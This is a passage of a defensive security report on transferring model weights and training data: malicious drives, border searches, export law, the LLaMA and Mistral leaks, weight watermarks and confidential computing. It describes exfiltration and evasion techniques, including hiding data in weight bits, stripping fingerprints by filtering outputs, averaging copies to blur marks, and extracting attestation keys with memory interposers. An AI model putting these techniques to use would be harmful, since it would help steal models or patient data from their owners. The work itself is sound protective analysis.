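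For a large training set that is going to Microsoft's cloud anyway, this is probably safer than a procedure a small company invents itself. But Microsoft has to decrypt the disks to upload their contents, so an owner who wants to keep a model secret from Microsoft must encrypt the files first. The service also moves data only into or out of Microsoft's cloud, so it cannot deliver a model to the hospital.

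### Malicious drives and cables

An attacker at the hospital's reception desk could not have read the encrypted model or changed it unnoticed. But they could have altered the drive to attack the computer that reads it.

When someone plugs in a USB device, the computer relies on the device to identify itself. In 2014 the security researchers Karsten Nohl and Jakob Lell showed that they could reprogram ordinary memory sticks to behave as keyboards and enter commands as if the user were typing. The malicious code is in the stick's controller chip, so antivirus software that scans the stick's files does not find it, and erasing the files does not remove it. A chip hidden in a cable can also type commands, so the recipient should use their own cables and throw away any that come in the parcel.

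More often, attackers put malicious files on an ordinary drive. In *Jumping the Air Gap* (2021), the security company ESET counted 17 malware frameworks (sets of tools that work together) that attackers had built for air-gapped networks over about 15 years. All 17 attacked Windows and used USB drives to cross the gap. The best known is Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant and probably got in on a USB stick. ESET has since found more. In 2024 it described tools that a group called GoldenJackal had used against a European government's air-gapped computers.

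Most of these frameworks were built for spying, so they also had to get data out. The malware copies documents to a hidden area of the drive, and when someone later connects the drive to an online computer, a second program sends them to the attacker. The capacity of a memory stick normally limits how much attackers can take, but a drive that carried 1 TB of weights into an air-gapped network has room to carry 1 TB out. That could include the customer's own fine-tuned model. The safest course is to destroy the drive at the destination. If it has to go back, staff should erase and check it first.

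The model may arrive as a pickle file, which can run harmful code. Scanners look for suspicious instructions in such files, but attackers can disguise these instructions, so a clean scan is weak evidence that the file is safe. If the sender has no Safetensors version, the recipient can convert the pickle file on an isolated computer and carry only the converted version inside.

Even in a Safetensors file, someone could hide data among the weights. Changing the last bit of a bfloat16 weight alters it by less than 1 per cent, which usually has little effect on the model's answers. In a model with 8 billion parameters, those last bits could hold 1 GB of hidden data. Hidden data on an incoming drive is fairly harmless, because it does nothing without another program to extract it. But an insider could use a model on an outgoing drive to smuggle out a gigabyte of patient records, and no ordinary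 scan would find them.

### Scanning stations

A scanning station is a separate computer that checks incoming drives before anything on them reaches the protected network. It should have no connection to that network. A good station runs a different operating system from the computers inside, so that malware written for them is less likely to work on it. It also accepts storage devices but rejects anything that identifies itself as a keyboard. It scans the files with several antivirus programs and copies the approved ones to a clean drive that belongs to the recipient, and only that drive goes inside. Afterwards, the station restores itself to a known state in case the incoming drive infected it.

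NIST recommends scanning portable drives but notes that erasing them gives more assurance. It suggests considering erasure for new drives before their first use, and for drives whose chain of custody the organisation cannot maintain. This works well for empty drives before a trip. But if the chain of custody is broken during delivery, erasing the drive also destroys the data being delivered, so the recipient must either rely on the scan or ask for another copy.

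The scanning station cannot search an encrypted file for malware. If it decrypts the files, it holds readable weights and the key, and an attacker who controls it can copy both. The hospital should then guard the station as carefully as the network behind it. Alternatively, the station can check only the drive and pass the encrypted files to an isolated computer inside, which decrypts and scans them. This keeps the key away from the station but lets unscanned files in, so it makes sense only if the recipient trusts the sender and can verify the signature first.

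Ordinary antivirus programs are also poorly suited to checking weights. Many skip very large files, and they look for known malicious code, which a table of numbers does not contain. For a Safetensors file, it is more useful to check that the format is valid, the tensors have the expected names and shapes, and the tensors account for every byte after the header. The station should reject any file type that the sender did not list in the inventory.

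A checking station that copies 460 megabytes a second needs about an hour for Kimi K3 and two days for an 80 TB training set. With one station, delivering that training set by a 21-hour courier trip, from Beijing or anywhere else, takes three days in total, although files that arrive over a network need checking too.

Training data needs a different check, because someone may have added examples that plant a backdoor. The SL5 draft requires all outside data to wait in an isolated staging area until it has passed automated checks and human review. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available methods cannot reliably detect backdoor examples made by a sophisticated attacker. Human review is also limited, since a person who spends ten seconds on each of 50,000 examples needs about 139 hours, or three and a half working weeks.

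## Taking devices across borders

Encryption keeps a thief from reading the data on a device, unless the thief can make the owner reveal the password. A border officer can lawfully ask for the password, copy the data it unlocks, and keep a device that stays locked. In some places, refusing to give the password is a crime. Carrying a model or dataset abroad may also require a licence, even if nobody inspects the luggage.

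### What officials can demand

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) can search the devices of people entering or leaving the country, usually without a warrant. In a basic search, an officer looks through the device by hand and needs no suspicion. In an advanced search, officers connect equipment that can copy everything on the device. BNN Bloomberg's *Electronic device searches by U.S. border officials are on the rise* (2025) explains that an advanced search requires either reasonable suspicion of a violation of law or a national security concern. The national security condition could plausibly cover an engineer carrying an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities. Since January 2026, CBP's directive has explicitly covered flash drives, according to The News International's *US border agents searching phones, smartwatches, sim cards, flash drives*.

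CBP searched 41,767 devices in the 2023 fiscal year, 47,047 in 2024 and 55,318 in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Navigating US Border Searches Of Electronic Devices*. UA.News' *Device searches at US border rise by more than 32%* reports 52,080 searches in the nine months to June 2026, of which 4,564 were advanced. With 419 million travellers in 2025, the odds of a search that year were about 1 in 7,600. That average may not apply to an AI engineer, because officers do not choose only at random. One reason for a search is a name that matches a person of interest in a government database.

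CBP says that travellers must present a device in a condition that allows officers to examine it, which in practice means unlocked. Travellers don't normally face prosecution just for withholding a password, but CBP can keep the device. Mondaq's *International Travel And Work Devices* adds that officers cannot refuse entry to a US citizen, but a foreigner who will not or cannot unlock a device may have trouble getting in.

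US courts disagree about the limits of device searches at the border. Seven federal appeals courts allow officers to search phones without a warrant, while two require a warrant in at least some circumstances, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported CBP increases searches of electronic devices at the border*. One of the two covers California, where many AI developers are based. A traveller whose phone has been searched at least five times has asked the Supreme Court to settle the question.

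In Britain, refusing to hand over a password can itself be a crime. Under Schedule 7 to the Terrorism Act 2000, police at ports and airports can question travellers without suspicion, to find out whether they are involved in terrorism, and can copy their devices. Anyone who wilfully refuses to cooperate faces up to three months in prison. In 2017 a court convicted Muhammad Rabbani, director of the campaign group Cage, for refusing to give police his passwords at Heathrow, but gave him only a conditional discharge. A 2019 law created a similar power to look for people working for hostile states, which is more relevant to the theft of model weights. Away from the border, the authorities can serve a notice demanding a decryption key, and refusing carries up to two years in prison, or five in a national security case. The Home Office publishes the number of people examined under Schedule 7, recently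 a few thousand a year, but this is not a count of device searches.

On 23 March 2026, Hong Kong introduced its own penalty for withholding passwords (Hong Kong Department of Justice paper). Police investigating national security cases can now demand "any password or other decryption method", and a person who refuses faces a year in prison and a fine of HK$100,000, about US$12,800 (The Star, *New Hong Kong rules force people to give up passwords*, 2026). The duty applies to suspects and to anyone who owns or possesses the equipment (Arab News, *New Hong Kong rules force people to give up passwords*, 2026), so it would cover a courier carrying somebody else's drive. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada warns that companies cannot refuse on the grounds of protecting trade secrets.

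The foundation also says that police need no warrant. The Hong Kong government replies that "under normal circumstances" officers must first get a magistrate to authorise the search. The government's account is closer to the text of the rules, though its wording leaves room for exceptions. That account also means that Hong Kong has not given border officers a general right to every visitor's password.

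In mainland China, customs officers can inspect what travellers bring in, and rules in force since July 2024 let state security officers inspect electronic devices. In an emergency, state security officers can do so on the spot if a senior official approves. Deliberately obstructing them can lead to ten days' detention, though it is less clear that withholding a password would count as obstruction. China publishes no regular figures for device searches.

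### Travelling with an empty laptop

The best preparation is to carry no sensitive data. The employer lends the traveller a laptop with a fresh operating system and only the few programs the job needs, so officials who copy it get nothing of value. The traveller leaves their usual laptop and phone at home.

A laptop without sensitive files can still give access to them. Saved passwords and automatic logins would let anyone using it open the company's servers, so the employer should switch off the traveller's remote access before the flight and restore it only when the traveller calls from the destination. Programs also often keep local copies of files that the user thinks are only online.

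After arriving, the traveller can work on the company's server through an encrypted connection or download what they need. Under US rules, leaving the data on the server while crossing the border is much safer than carrying it on a locked drive. Steptoe's *Navigating US Border Searches of Electronic Devices* notes that officers can search what is on a device but generally not data in cloud services, and US Customs and Border Protection says it disables a device's network connections before a search.

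The method depends on a fast, unrestricted network. Downloading a 140 GB model over a hotel connection of 20 megabits a second would take more than 15 hours. China and Russia block many of the VPNs that companies use for encrypted connections, so a company may need a government-approved line instead. Some countries also require a permit to import encryption software, though many exempt software that comes with an ordinary laptop. The employer has to check network access and import rules before the trip, since an engineer who finds the connection blocked on arrival will be tempted to email the files.

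A traveller who has to carry the data should not also carry the key. If the private key is already at the destination, or a colleague at home holds the passphrase, the traveller can truthfully say they cannot open the drive.

Officials may not believe a traveller who says a colleague holds the passphrase, and can keep the drive either way. Under the British law on formal notices, the prosecution has to show that the person had the key at some point, which protects a courier who never had it. A foreigner entering the US benefits less from not having the key, because being unable to unlock a device can cause the same trouble as refusing to. Officials could also tell the traveller to phone the colleague. The colleague should therefore release the passphrase only after a check the traveller could not pass from an airport interview room, such as a video call with someone the colleague knows at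 the destination office. The traveller should know roughly what is on the drive and who holds the key, because a false answer to an officer may be a crime in itself.

A laptop that was empty at the start of the trip holds downloaded files by the end. Border powers also apply to travellers leaving a country, so the traveller should erase those files and end the remote access before going to the airport.

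After the trip, the company should keep the laptop off its network until somebody has examined it, especially if officials took it out of the traveller's sight. Reinstalling the operating system may not undo tampering, and an inspection can miss it. Scrapping a cheap loan laptop is more reliable, and often costs less than paying a specialist to examine it.

### When carrying weights counts as an export

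The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main US rules on exporting commercial technology. They cover intangible technology as well as physical goods, as Lawfare explains, and count taking an item out of the country in any manner as an export. An engineer who flies to London with a controlled file has exported it, even if nobody else sees it and the engineer brings it back. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign colleague inside the US also counts as an export to the colleague's home country, known as a "deemed export".

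Before the trip, the company has to work out whether export rules control the file. The rules generally do not apply to weights that a developer has already published. For other files, the company looks for a matching entry on the government's control list, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). A file that matches no entry can be taken to most destinations without a licence, but not to embargoed countries, to banned organisations or for certain military uses. Other material on the laptop, such as chip designs or notes on a customer's weapons work, can need a licence even when the weights do not.

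If the file does need a licence, encryption can sometimes remove the requirement. Section 734.18 of the EAR says that sending, taking or storing technology or software is not an export if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is unclassified.
- It stays encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party gets the means to decrypt it.
- The encryption uses modules that meet FIPS 140-2 or its successors, with sound key management, or something at least as effective.
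- Nobody intentionally stores it in Russia or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China.

The word "taking" covers carrying a drive, and the sender and recipient can be the same person, so an engineer could encrypt a controlled file in Boston, carry it to the company's London office and open it there. If a foreign colleague then reads the file, that is a separate release and may need a licence. Giving someone the key may also need one.

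A border search makes these conditions hard to meet. An engineer who gives an officer the password gives a third party the means to decrypt the file, and probably loses the exception at that moment. Again, it is safest for the engineer to travel without the key. The exception does not cover a week in Shanghai, because a drive kept in a hotel safe there is stored in China.

### The US control on closed weights

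The control list had an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, for 22 months. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also restricted exports of advanced chips. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and exporting them to any country would have required a licence. It excluded published weights and the weights of any closed model trained with less computing than the most powerful open model. BIS believed that no existing model met these criteria yet.

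An exception would have let companies based in the US and certain allied countries export such weights to most places. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that these companies could store the most advanced US weights abroad only under stringent security conditions. An ordinary work laptop would have been very unlikely to meet those conditions.

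Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect because the department had not yet formally repealed it. Many people had assumed that the control no longer applied.

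On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used another route to control two models. It sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models or transfer them to any foreigner, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and switched the models off for everyone. According to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), the department allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June.

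Lawyers questioned whether the letter had a sound legal basis. An essay in the Harvard Law Review doubted that the department had relied on the control list, and Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* pointed out that the weights never left US territory when foreign customers used the models over the internet. The second objection does not apply to someone who carries the weights abroad on a drive, because the weights then leave US territory.

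BIS finally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed ECCN 4E091, along with the exception for allied companies and a provision that had extended the control to some weights produced abroad. The new rule took effect immediately, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It focuses on chips, including those in foreign data centres that Chinese companies use remotely, as the company that flew its training data to Malaysia did.

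As of December 2026, no entry on the US list names model weights. But the June letter took effect within hours, so an engineer due to fly that evening with a copy of Fable 5 would have had to leave it behind. A developer of frontier models should check the current rules on the day of travel.

### Separate rules for datasets

Export controls mostly cover technology with military or strategic uses. Medical records fall under data protection and security laws, which apply based more on who gets access to the data than on where the device is.

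**The European Union.** The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area. In guidelines adopted in 2023, the European Data Protection Board defines a transfer as one organisation making data available to a separate one in another country. An employee who takes a work laptop to India, or reads the company's files from there, has not made a transfer, because the employee is part of the company. The employer must still keep the data safe, and the board says employers may conclude that employees should not take their laptops to some countries. If the employee gives a copy to an Indian hospital, that is a transfer and needs a legal basis such as the EU's standard contract terms. The GDPR still applies to a company's encrypted records if the company holds the key.

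**The United States.** A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 limits access to bulk data about Americans by China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and by people and companies tied to them. "Bulk" means health records on more than 10,000 people, or human genomes from more than 100, within 12 months. The rule applies even if the records are encrypted or the names removed. It bans selling or licensing such data to those recipients, and sets security requirements for contracts that give them access as suppliers, employees or investors. An American employee who carries records to China and shows them to nobody has not obviously made any of these deals. Hiring a contractor there to debug the same files would more clearly be one, because it gives a supplier access to the data.

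**China.** China restricts the export of personal data. Under rules from March 2024, an organisation that exports sensitive personal data, including medical records, about fewer than 10,000 people in a calendar year generally has to file a standard contract with the regulator or obtain a certificate. For 10,000 or more people, it needs a government security assessment. Operators of critical infrastructure need the assessment to export personal data about any number of people, and anyone exporting what the government classes as "important data" needs it too. The exemptions include foreign data that an organisation brings into China for processing and takes out again, as long as it adds no Chinese personal data or important data. Letting someone abroad read records on a server in China also counts as exporting them.

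### A week in Shanghai

Suppose a company in Boston fine-tunes an open model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 licensed notes about 12,000 American patients. One of its engineers is about to spend a week at a hospital in Shanghai, demonstrating the model and fixing faults. Her work laptop holds the notes and the fine-tuned model.

She leaves the notes in Boston. A licence for medical data normally limits who can see the data and often where they can keep it, so taking the notes abroad could breach the contract even if nobody opened the laptop. The dataset covers 12,000 patients, which is above the Justice Department's threshold, and giving the hospital's staff access under a service contract would trigger the security requirements. She also does not need the notes for a demonstration.

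Export law is less of an obstacle to the model. Multiplying parameters by training tokens by six gives a rough count of the calculations in training. If the base model's developer used 15 trillion tokens, the total is:

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup>

That is under 1 per cent of the threshold in the old ECCN 4E091, so the model would have been outside that control even while the control existed. The company still has to check that the hospital is not on a US list of restricted organisations.

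The patient notes cause more trouble because the model may have memorised some of them. In one example in the Justice Department's rule, a chatbot can reproduce the health data used to train it, and selling Chinese companies access to the chatbot counts as a banned sale of the data. Data licences can also apply to the model. PhysioNet, which distributes a widely used set of American hospital records, tells researchers to treat models trained on those records as sensitive.

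The company could test the model for memorised passages, but the test might miss some. For a demonstration, it would do better to train a second adapter on invented notes and put that on a loan laptop. The engineer has to carry the open base model on the laptop too, because China blocks Hugging Face. If officials at either border copy everything, they get no patient data, and the company exposes only the demonstration adapter.

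This adapter will probably perform worse than the real one, which the hospital may ask to see. The engineer could carry the real adapter encrypted and get the key by phone after she arrives, since a 32-byte key doesn't need a fast connection. But someone may be listening to the call, and the adapter would be decrypted on a laptop in a country where the company cannot protect it. The company should send the real adapter only if it could accept losing it and its lawyers are satisfied about the memorised notes.

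During the week, the model misreads the records of 300 of the hospital's own patients. Even 300 medical records need a contract or certificate before she can take them home, or the full assessment if the hospital counts as critical infrastructure. Letting a colleague in Boston log in to view them would also count as an export. So she uses the hospital's computers to find the fault, and takes back the corrected code and a description of the problem with no patient text in it. In Boston, she hands the laptop to the IT department without connecting it to anything.

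## Giving weights or data to an outside organisation

Encryption protects a copy from third parties but not from the organisation that receives it. A recipient who can decrypt a model can also save a readable version, and the sender has no technical control over that version. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks mentioned earlier both came through recipients the developers had approved.

### LLaMA and the Mistral leak

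In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta normally gave access only to approved researchers, government officials and members of civil society. Applicants had to accept a non-commercial licence, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Runaway LLaMA*, and CyberScoop says Meta decided applications case by case. About a week after the announcement, somebody on the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the files. BitTorrent passes files directly between users, so Meta had no central server to shut down.

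Meta did all its checks before the download. Afterwards, a researcher had ordinary readable files, about 236 GB for the whole model family at two bytes per parameter, and only the licence forbade passing them on. Vetting also becomes less effective as the number of recipients grows. If Meta had approved 1,000 people and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak would have been 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63 per cent.

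Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left in the files a unique code meant to identify leakers, and that Meta had taken no visible action. No other outlet seems to have confirmed this, and Meta does not appear to have publicly named anyone.

Meta tried to have the files removed instead. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a code-sharing site, and GitHub acted against a network of 403 linked repositories. In *Legal issue(s)*, osanseviero, a staff member at Hugging Face, told users that Hugging Face had received a similar request. The notices may have made the files harder to find, but they did not remove copies that people had already downloaded. In June, Senator Hawley's office (2023) published a letter in which he and another US senator criticised the "seemingly minimal protections" of the release. A month later, Meta let almost anyone download the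 next version, Llama 2.

The French company Mistral had shared its model with far fewer people. In January 2024, an anonymous user put a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. The Decoder reported that testers found it as good as Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, in most of their tests. VentureBeat described speculation that Mistral had leaked it on purpose.

On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed the leak on an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, in a post that Dataconomy (2024) reproduces. He said the leaked copy was quantised (compressed to fewer bits per weight) and watermarked, and that the model was an old one Mistral had built from Llama 2. Mensch did not say whether the watermark had led Mistral to the customer, so the case is weak evidence that watermarks work. He suggested on the model's Hugging Face page that the poster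 might credit Mistral, and did not demand that Hugging Face take the model down.

Mistral lost little because it had already built better models. An owner can limit its own losses by giving early customers an older or smaller model until they need the latest one.

### What a contract can do

A contract should specify who may use the weights, on which machines and until when. It should forbid passing them on and specify whether the recipient may fine-tune or compress them, since each altered version is another copy to track. It should also require the recipient to report a loss within a day or so and, when the agreement ends, to confirm in writing that it has destroyed every copy.

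These terms give the recipient a reason to be careful, but they do not bind strangers who download a leaked model. They also may not cover the loss, since a customer with $2 million in the bank cannot compensate a developer for a model that cost $78 million to train. Copyright is an uncertain substitute because many countries have not settled whether it protects weights. A contract that treats the weights as a trade secret gives the owner another claim, at least against the recipient.

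Some licences run for a limited time or cover a limited number of machines. A program can enforce these limits, for example by refusing to start after a certain date, but only if the recipient has to use that program. Someone with readable weights can load them into other software.

To enforce a contract, the owner also has to show which recipient leaked the model. If 20 customers have identical files, the owner can't tell from the leaked copy alone which of them leaked it.

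### How an owner marks each copy

An owner can encode the recipient's identity in tiny changes to the weights. One common method spreads each bit of this mark across many weights. The owner chooses R weights at random and assigns each one +1 or −1 in a secret pattern. To write a 1, the owner adds a small amount γ to the weights assigned +1 and subtracts it from those assigned −1. To write a 0, the owner does the opposite.

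To read the bit, the owner multiplies each of these weights by its +1 or −1 and adds up the results. The deliberate changes all push the total the same way and contribute γR. The original weights mostly cancel out, leaving noise of about σ√R, where σ is the standard deviation of the weights, a measure of how widely they vary. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, set the strength of their mark at:

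γ = 6σ ÷ √R

The total is then 6σ√R, or six times the noise, and its sign shows whether the bit is 1 or 0. With a million weights, γ is only 0.6 per cent of σ. Someone who does not know the pattern cannot tell a change this small from ordinary variation.

Brown and colleagues wrote a 128-bit message into one layer of a model, recording when and where the copy originated. They added spare bits so that software could correct reading errors, and chose changes that fine-tuning was unlikely to undo. Computing the mark took a tenth of a second on a data-centre graphics processor. An owner could store a customer number in the same 128 bits.

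The owner can read this kind of mark only after obtaining the leaked files. If a thief keeps the files and sells access to the model, the owner can only send it questions. Developers prepare for this by training a model to give a particular response to a secret phrase, or trigger. *EmbTracker* (2026) describes a way to give each recipient a different trigger. The owner replaces the numbers that represent a few chosen words in that recipient's copy, so the model doesn't have to be retrained for each recipient.

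Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, combined both approaches. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The owner trains a set of 64 adapters once, four for each of 16 positions in a code. To make a customer's copy, the owner picks one adapter for each position and merges all 16 into the weights. This allows:

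4<sup>16</sup> ≈ 4.3 billion different codes

Each position in the code has its own trigger. When the trigger comes before a prompt, the adapter chosen for that position makes the router pick a particular expert, which reveals the code's value there. The owner can also compare the leaked weights with the unmarked original to see which adapters were merged into them. If the owner has only the model's text answers, they can test which code would make those answers most likely.

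For a model with 15.7 billion parameters, training the adapters took 2.1 hours and making each new copy took 3.2 seconds. Liu and colleagues made 50 copies of each of five models and read every code correctly from the weights. They recovered 234 of 240 complete codes from text answers alone.

They call the effect on quality negligible, and the marked models kept 96.9 per cent of the originals' accuracy on average. But DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from 45.7 to 38.3 per cent on a reading test, and a Moonshot model fell from 55.8 to 49.9 per cent on a coding test. A customer could well notice losses of that size. An owner should test each marked model on the customer's kind of work before sending it.

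Marking also adds work to a delivery. Each copy has a different hash, so the owner has to sign and encrypt each one separately. Two recipients who compare hashes will see that their copies differ and may guess why.

### Whether marks survive

A leaker may alter a model to remove its mark or to make the model more useful. Fine-tuning changes the weights, compression rounds them, and merging blends them with those of another model.

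Brown and colleagues fine-tuned their marked model on 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3 per cent of the raw bits came out wrong, and error correction recovered the whole message. But this was a short round of training. A set of 50,000 patient notes at about 1,000 tokens each is roughly 40 times as large. They also did not test whether the mark survives deliberate attempts to remove it.

Liu and colleagues did test deliberate removal, but their fine-tuning was also brief, at 300 steps of two examples each, and left at least 98 per cent of the code positions readable. When they removed the least-used quarter of the experts in the marked layers, the router readings became unreliable, with only 69 to 77 per cent of positions correct, but comparing the weights with the originals still recovered the whole code. This comparison also worked after two kinds of compression to 2 bits per weight and a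 third kind to 3 bits, which is about as far as people compress models for ordinary use.

Older marks based on triggers have done worse. *KinGuard* (2026) and *DNF* (2026) both report that fine-tuning completely erased a mark called Chain&Hash (*DNF* calls it HashChain, apparently the same method). They disagree about instructional fingerprinting, which trains the model to give a set answer to rare tokens. *KinGuard* found it unreliable after fine-tuning and quickly lost in merging. In *DNF*'s tests, it kept a 100 per cent success rate after fine-tuning and survived merging much better than HashChain. The two teams may have used different models and settings. Each was also promoting its own new mark, so it had some interest in the older ones doing badly. An owner should test a mark on the actual model before relying on it.

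Several recipients can also average their copies to blur the marks. *BlackCATT* (2026) warns that standard ways of embedding marks are inherently vulnerable to this. Liu and colleagues chose their codes so that an average still reveals who contributed to it. With 100 customers, they identified every member of groups of up to 20. With 10,000 customers, the limit fell to five, because more combinations of customers could have produced the same average.

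They tested only simple averaging, but *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that users can also combine parts of different copies or take the median of each weight across copies.

A further weakness of checks that rely on questioning the model is that the thief controls the answers. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten marking methods against a host who had the weights and sold access to the model. The host sometimes discarded the most likely words at the start of each answer, which removes a memorised response but leaves most ordinary answers usable. The host also blocked questions that looked unnatural. Such tricks evaded every check for eight of the methods, 94 per cent for another and 65 per cent for the last. They leave the mark in the weights, so an owner who obtains the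 files, perhaps through a court order, may still be able to read it.

Even a clearly read mark identifies only which customer's copy leaked, not who leaked it. A hacker may have stolen it from the customer. The customer might also accuse the owner of leaking it, since the owner can make a copy with any customer's mark. Both sides should therefore sign a record of the delivered file's hash, and the owner should delete its own marked copy after delivery. Marks cannot help trace the source if an insider at the developer leaks the unmarked original.

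Marks can help identify a leaker and may deter people who know about them, but they do not prevent a leak. To prevent one, the owner has to keep the recipient from reading the weights.

### Running a model that the customer cannot read

Confidential computing lets a customer run a model on its own server without getting readable weights. It relies on remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the software it is running. The owner checks the statement before releasing the key:

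1. The owner encrypts the weights with a data key and sends the encrypted files over a network or on a drive, but keeps the key.
2. The customer starts a protected virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key that is not supposed to leave the chip.
3. The processor hashes the software in the virtual machine and signs a statement containing the hash. It uses an attestation key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The statement also includes a random number from the owner, which prevents the customer from reusing an old statement, and a public key that the virtual machine has just generated. A graphics processor that supports this produces a signed statement too.
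4. The owner's key server checks the signatures, the random number and the firmware version. It also compares the software's hash with the one the owner has approved.
5. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the data key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it back.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and runs the model. The customer sends prompts and receives answers.

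The owner has to examine the approved software carefully, because if it has a command for saving the model to an ordinary disk, the customer can use it and the attestation will still be valid. Confidential computing also doesn't stop the customer from training an imitation on the model's answers.

This arrangement can enforce a time-limited licence. The key disappears from memory when the server shuts down, so the server needs the owner's approval each time it restarts, and the owner can refuse once the licence has expired. The owner cannot easily stop a server that never restarts, unless the approved software is written to request approval again every day or so. On an air-gapped network, somebody has to carry the statement out and the encrypted key back in, or the owner has to trust a key server inside the network.

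Google offers its closed Gemini models in this way through Google Distributed Cloud, which provides Google's services on servers in a customer's own building. Hecht announced in *NVIDIA Brings Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises With Google Cloud* that Gemini would run there on NVIDIA's Blackwell processors with confidential computing. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* names the company's PowerEdge XE9780 as one suitable server. NVIDIA says Gemini is in preview on Blackwell and the newer Blackwell Ultra.

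This protects both the customer's data and the owner's model. A hospital can put patient records into Gemini without sending them to Google's data centres, and NVIDIA promises that prompts and fine-tuning data stay encrypted. The Paypers reports that model owners can also protect their models from unauthorised access or tampering. These descriptions come from companies selling the service or from reports of their announcements, and Google's exact steps may differ from the general ones above.

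### Physical attacks on protected memory

A customer with a server in its own building can open the case. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that exploit this access. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | What the interposer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Redirects the processor to the wrong part of memory |
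| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted data on its way to and from memory |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted data on its way to and from memory |

TEE.fail matters most for current servers because they use DDR5 memory. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that the attack takes three minutes but requires control of the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system. Getting that control is a serious obstacle for a thief, but not for a customer who administers the server. Wombatech (2025) points out that chipmakers promise protection even against an attacker who has taken over the kernel.

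The attack exploits a weakness of XTS-AES that also affects disk encryption. Identical data written to the same place always gives the same encrypted result. SC Media reports that Intel and AMD both encrypt memory this way. The researchers could work out secret keys by recording many encrypted blocks and looking for repeats. According to The Hacker News (2025), they obtained attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status.

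A stolen attestation key is worse than a single look at protected memory, because its holder can use an unprotected computer to sign a false statement that the computer is running the approved software. The owner's key server would accept the statement and send the data key, and the attacker could then save the weights as an unencrypted file. The researchers also used stolen keys to defeat NVIDIA's protection for graphics processors, which depends on a protected virtual machine on the main processor.

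SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD both published advisories about TEE.fail, but according to SC Media neither plans a fix. Both companies say physical attacks are outside what these products protect against. NVIDIA responded that physical security around a server reduces the risk. These replies are reasonable for a cloud company that guards its own data centre, but they offer little reassurance to a developer whose model is in a customer's building, where the customer controls physical security.

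Confidential computing is still worthwhile in a customer's building because it protects the weights from remote hackers and from employees without the skill or time to open a server. To make a physical attack harder, the owner can put the server in a sealed cabinet with an alarm and inspect it regularly. The key server can also accept statements only from the processors the owner installed, so that an attacker cannot use a key taken from a second-hand machine. If the weights leaked anyway, a mark in them would help to identify the customer.

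No mainstream laptop appears to offer comparable protection for a large model in use. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the technologies behind protected virtual machines, are for server processors, and NVIDIA's equivalent is for data-centre and some professional graphics cards. Intel removed an older feature, SGX, from its laptop processors several years ago. Some business laptops with Intel vPro or AMD Ryzen PRO processors can encrypt all their memory, but programs on the laptop can still read the data, so this does not hide a model from the laptop's user. Macs have a Secure Enclave, but it protects keys and is not meant for running someone else's model. If a recipient must not be able to copy the weights, the model should stay on a server and send only its answers to the laptop.

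### Sending a dataset or keeping it in place

A research partner usually needs to work with training data directly, so hiding it in protected memory is less useful. The owner can either send a copy or let the partner work on the data where it is kept.

PhysioNet, the distributor of American hospital records mentioned earlier, lets researchers download copies. For its more sensitive collections, they must first prove who they are, complete a course on research with human subjects and sign an agreement. Researchers can then use their own software and computers, but PhysioNet depends on thousands of people to keep their copies safe.

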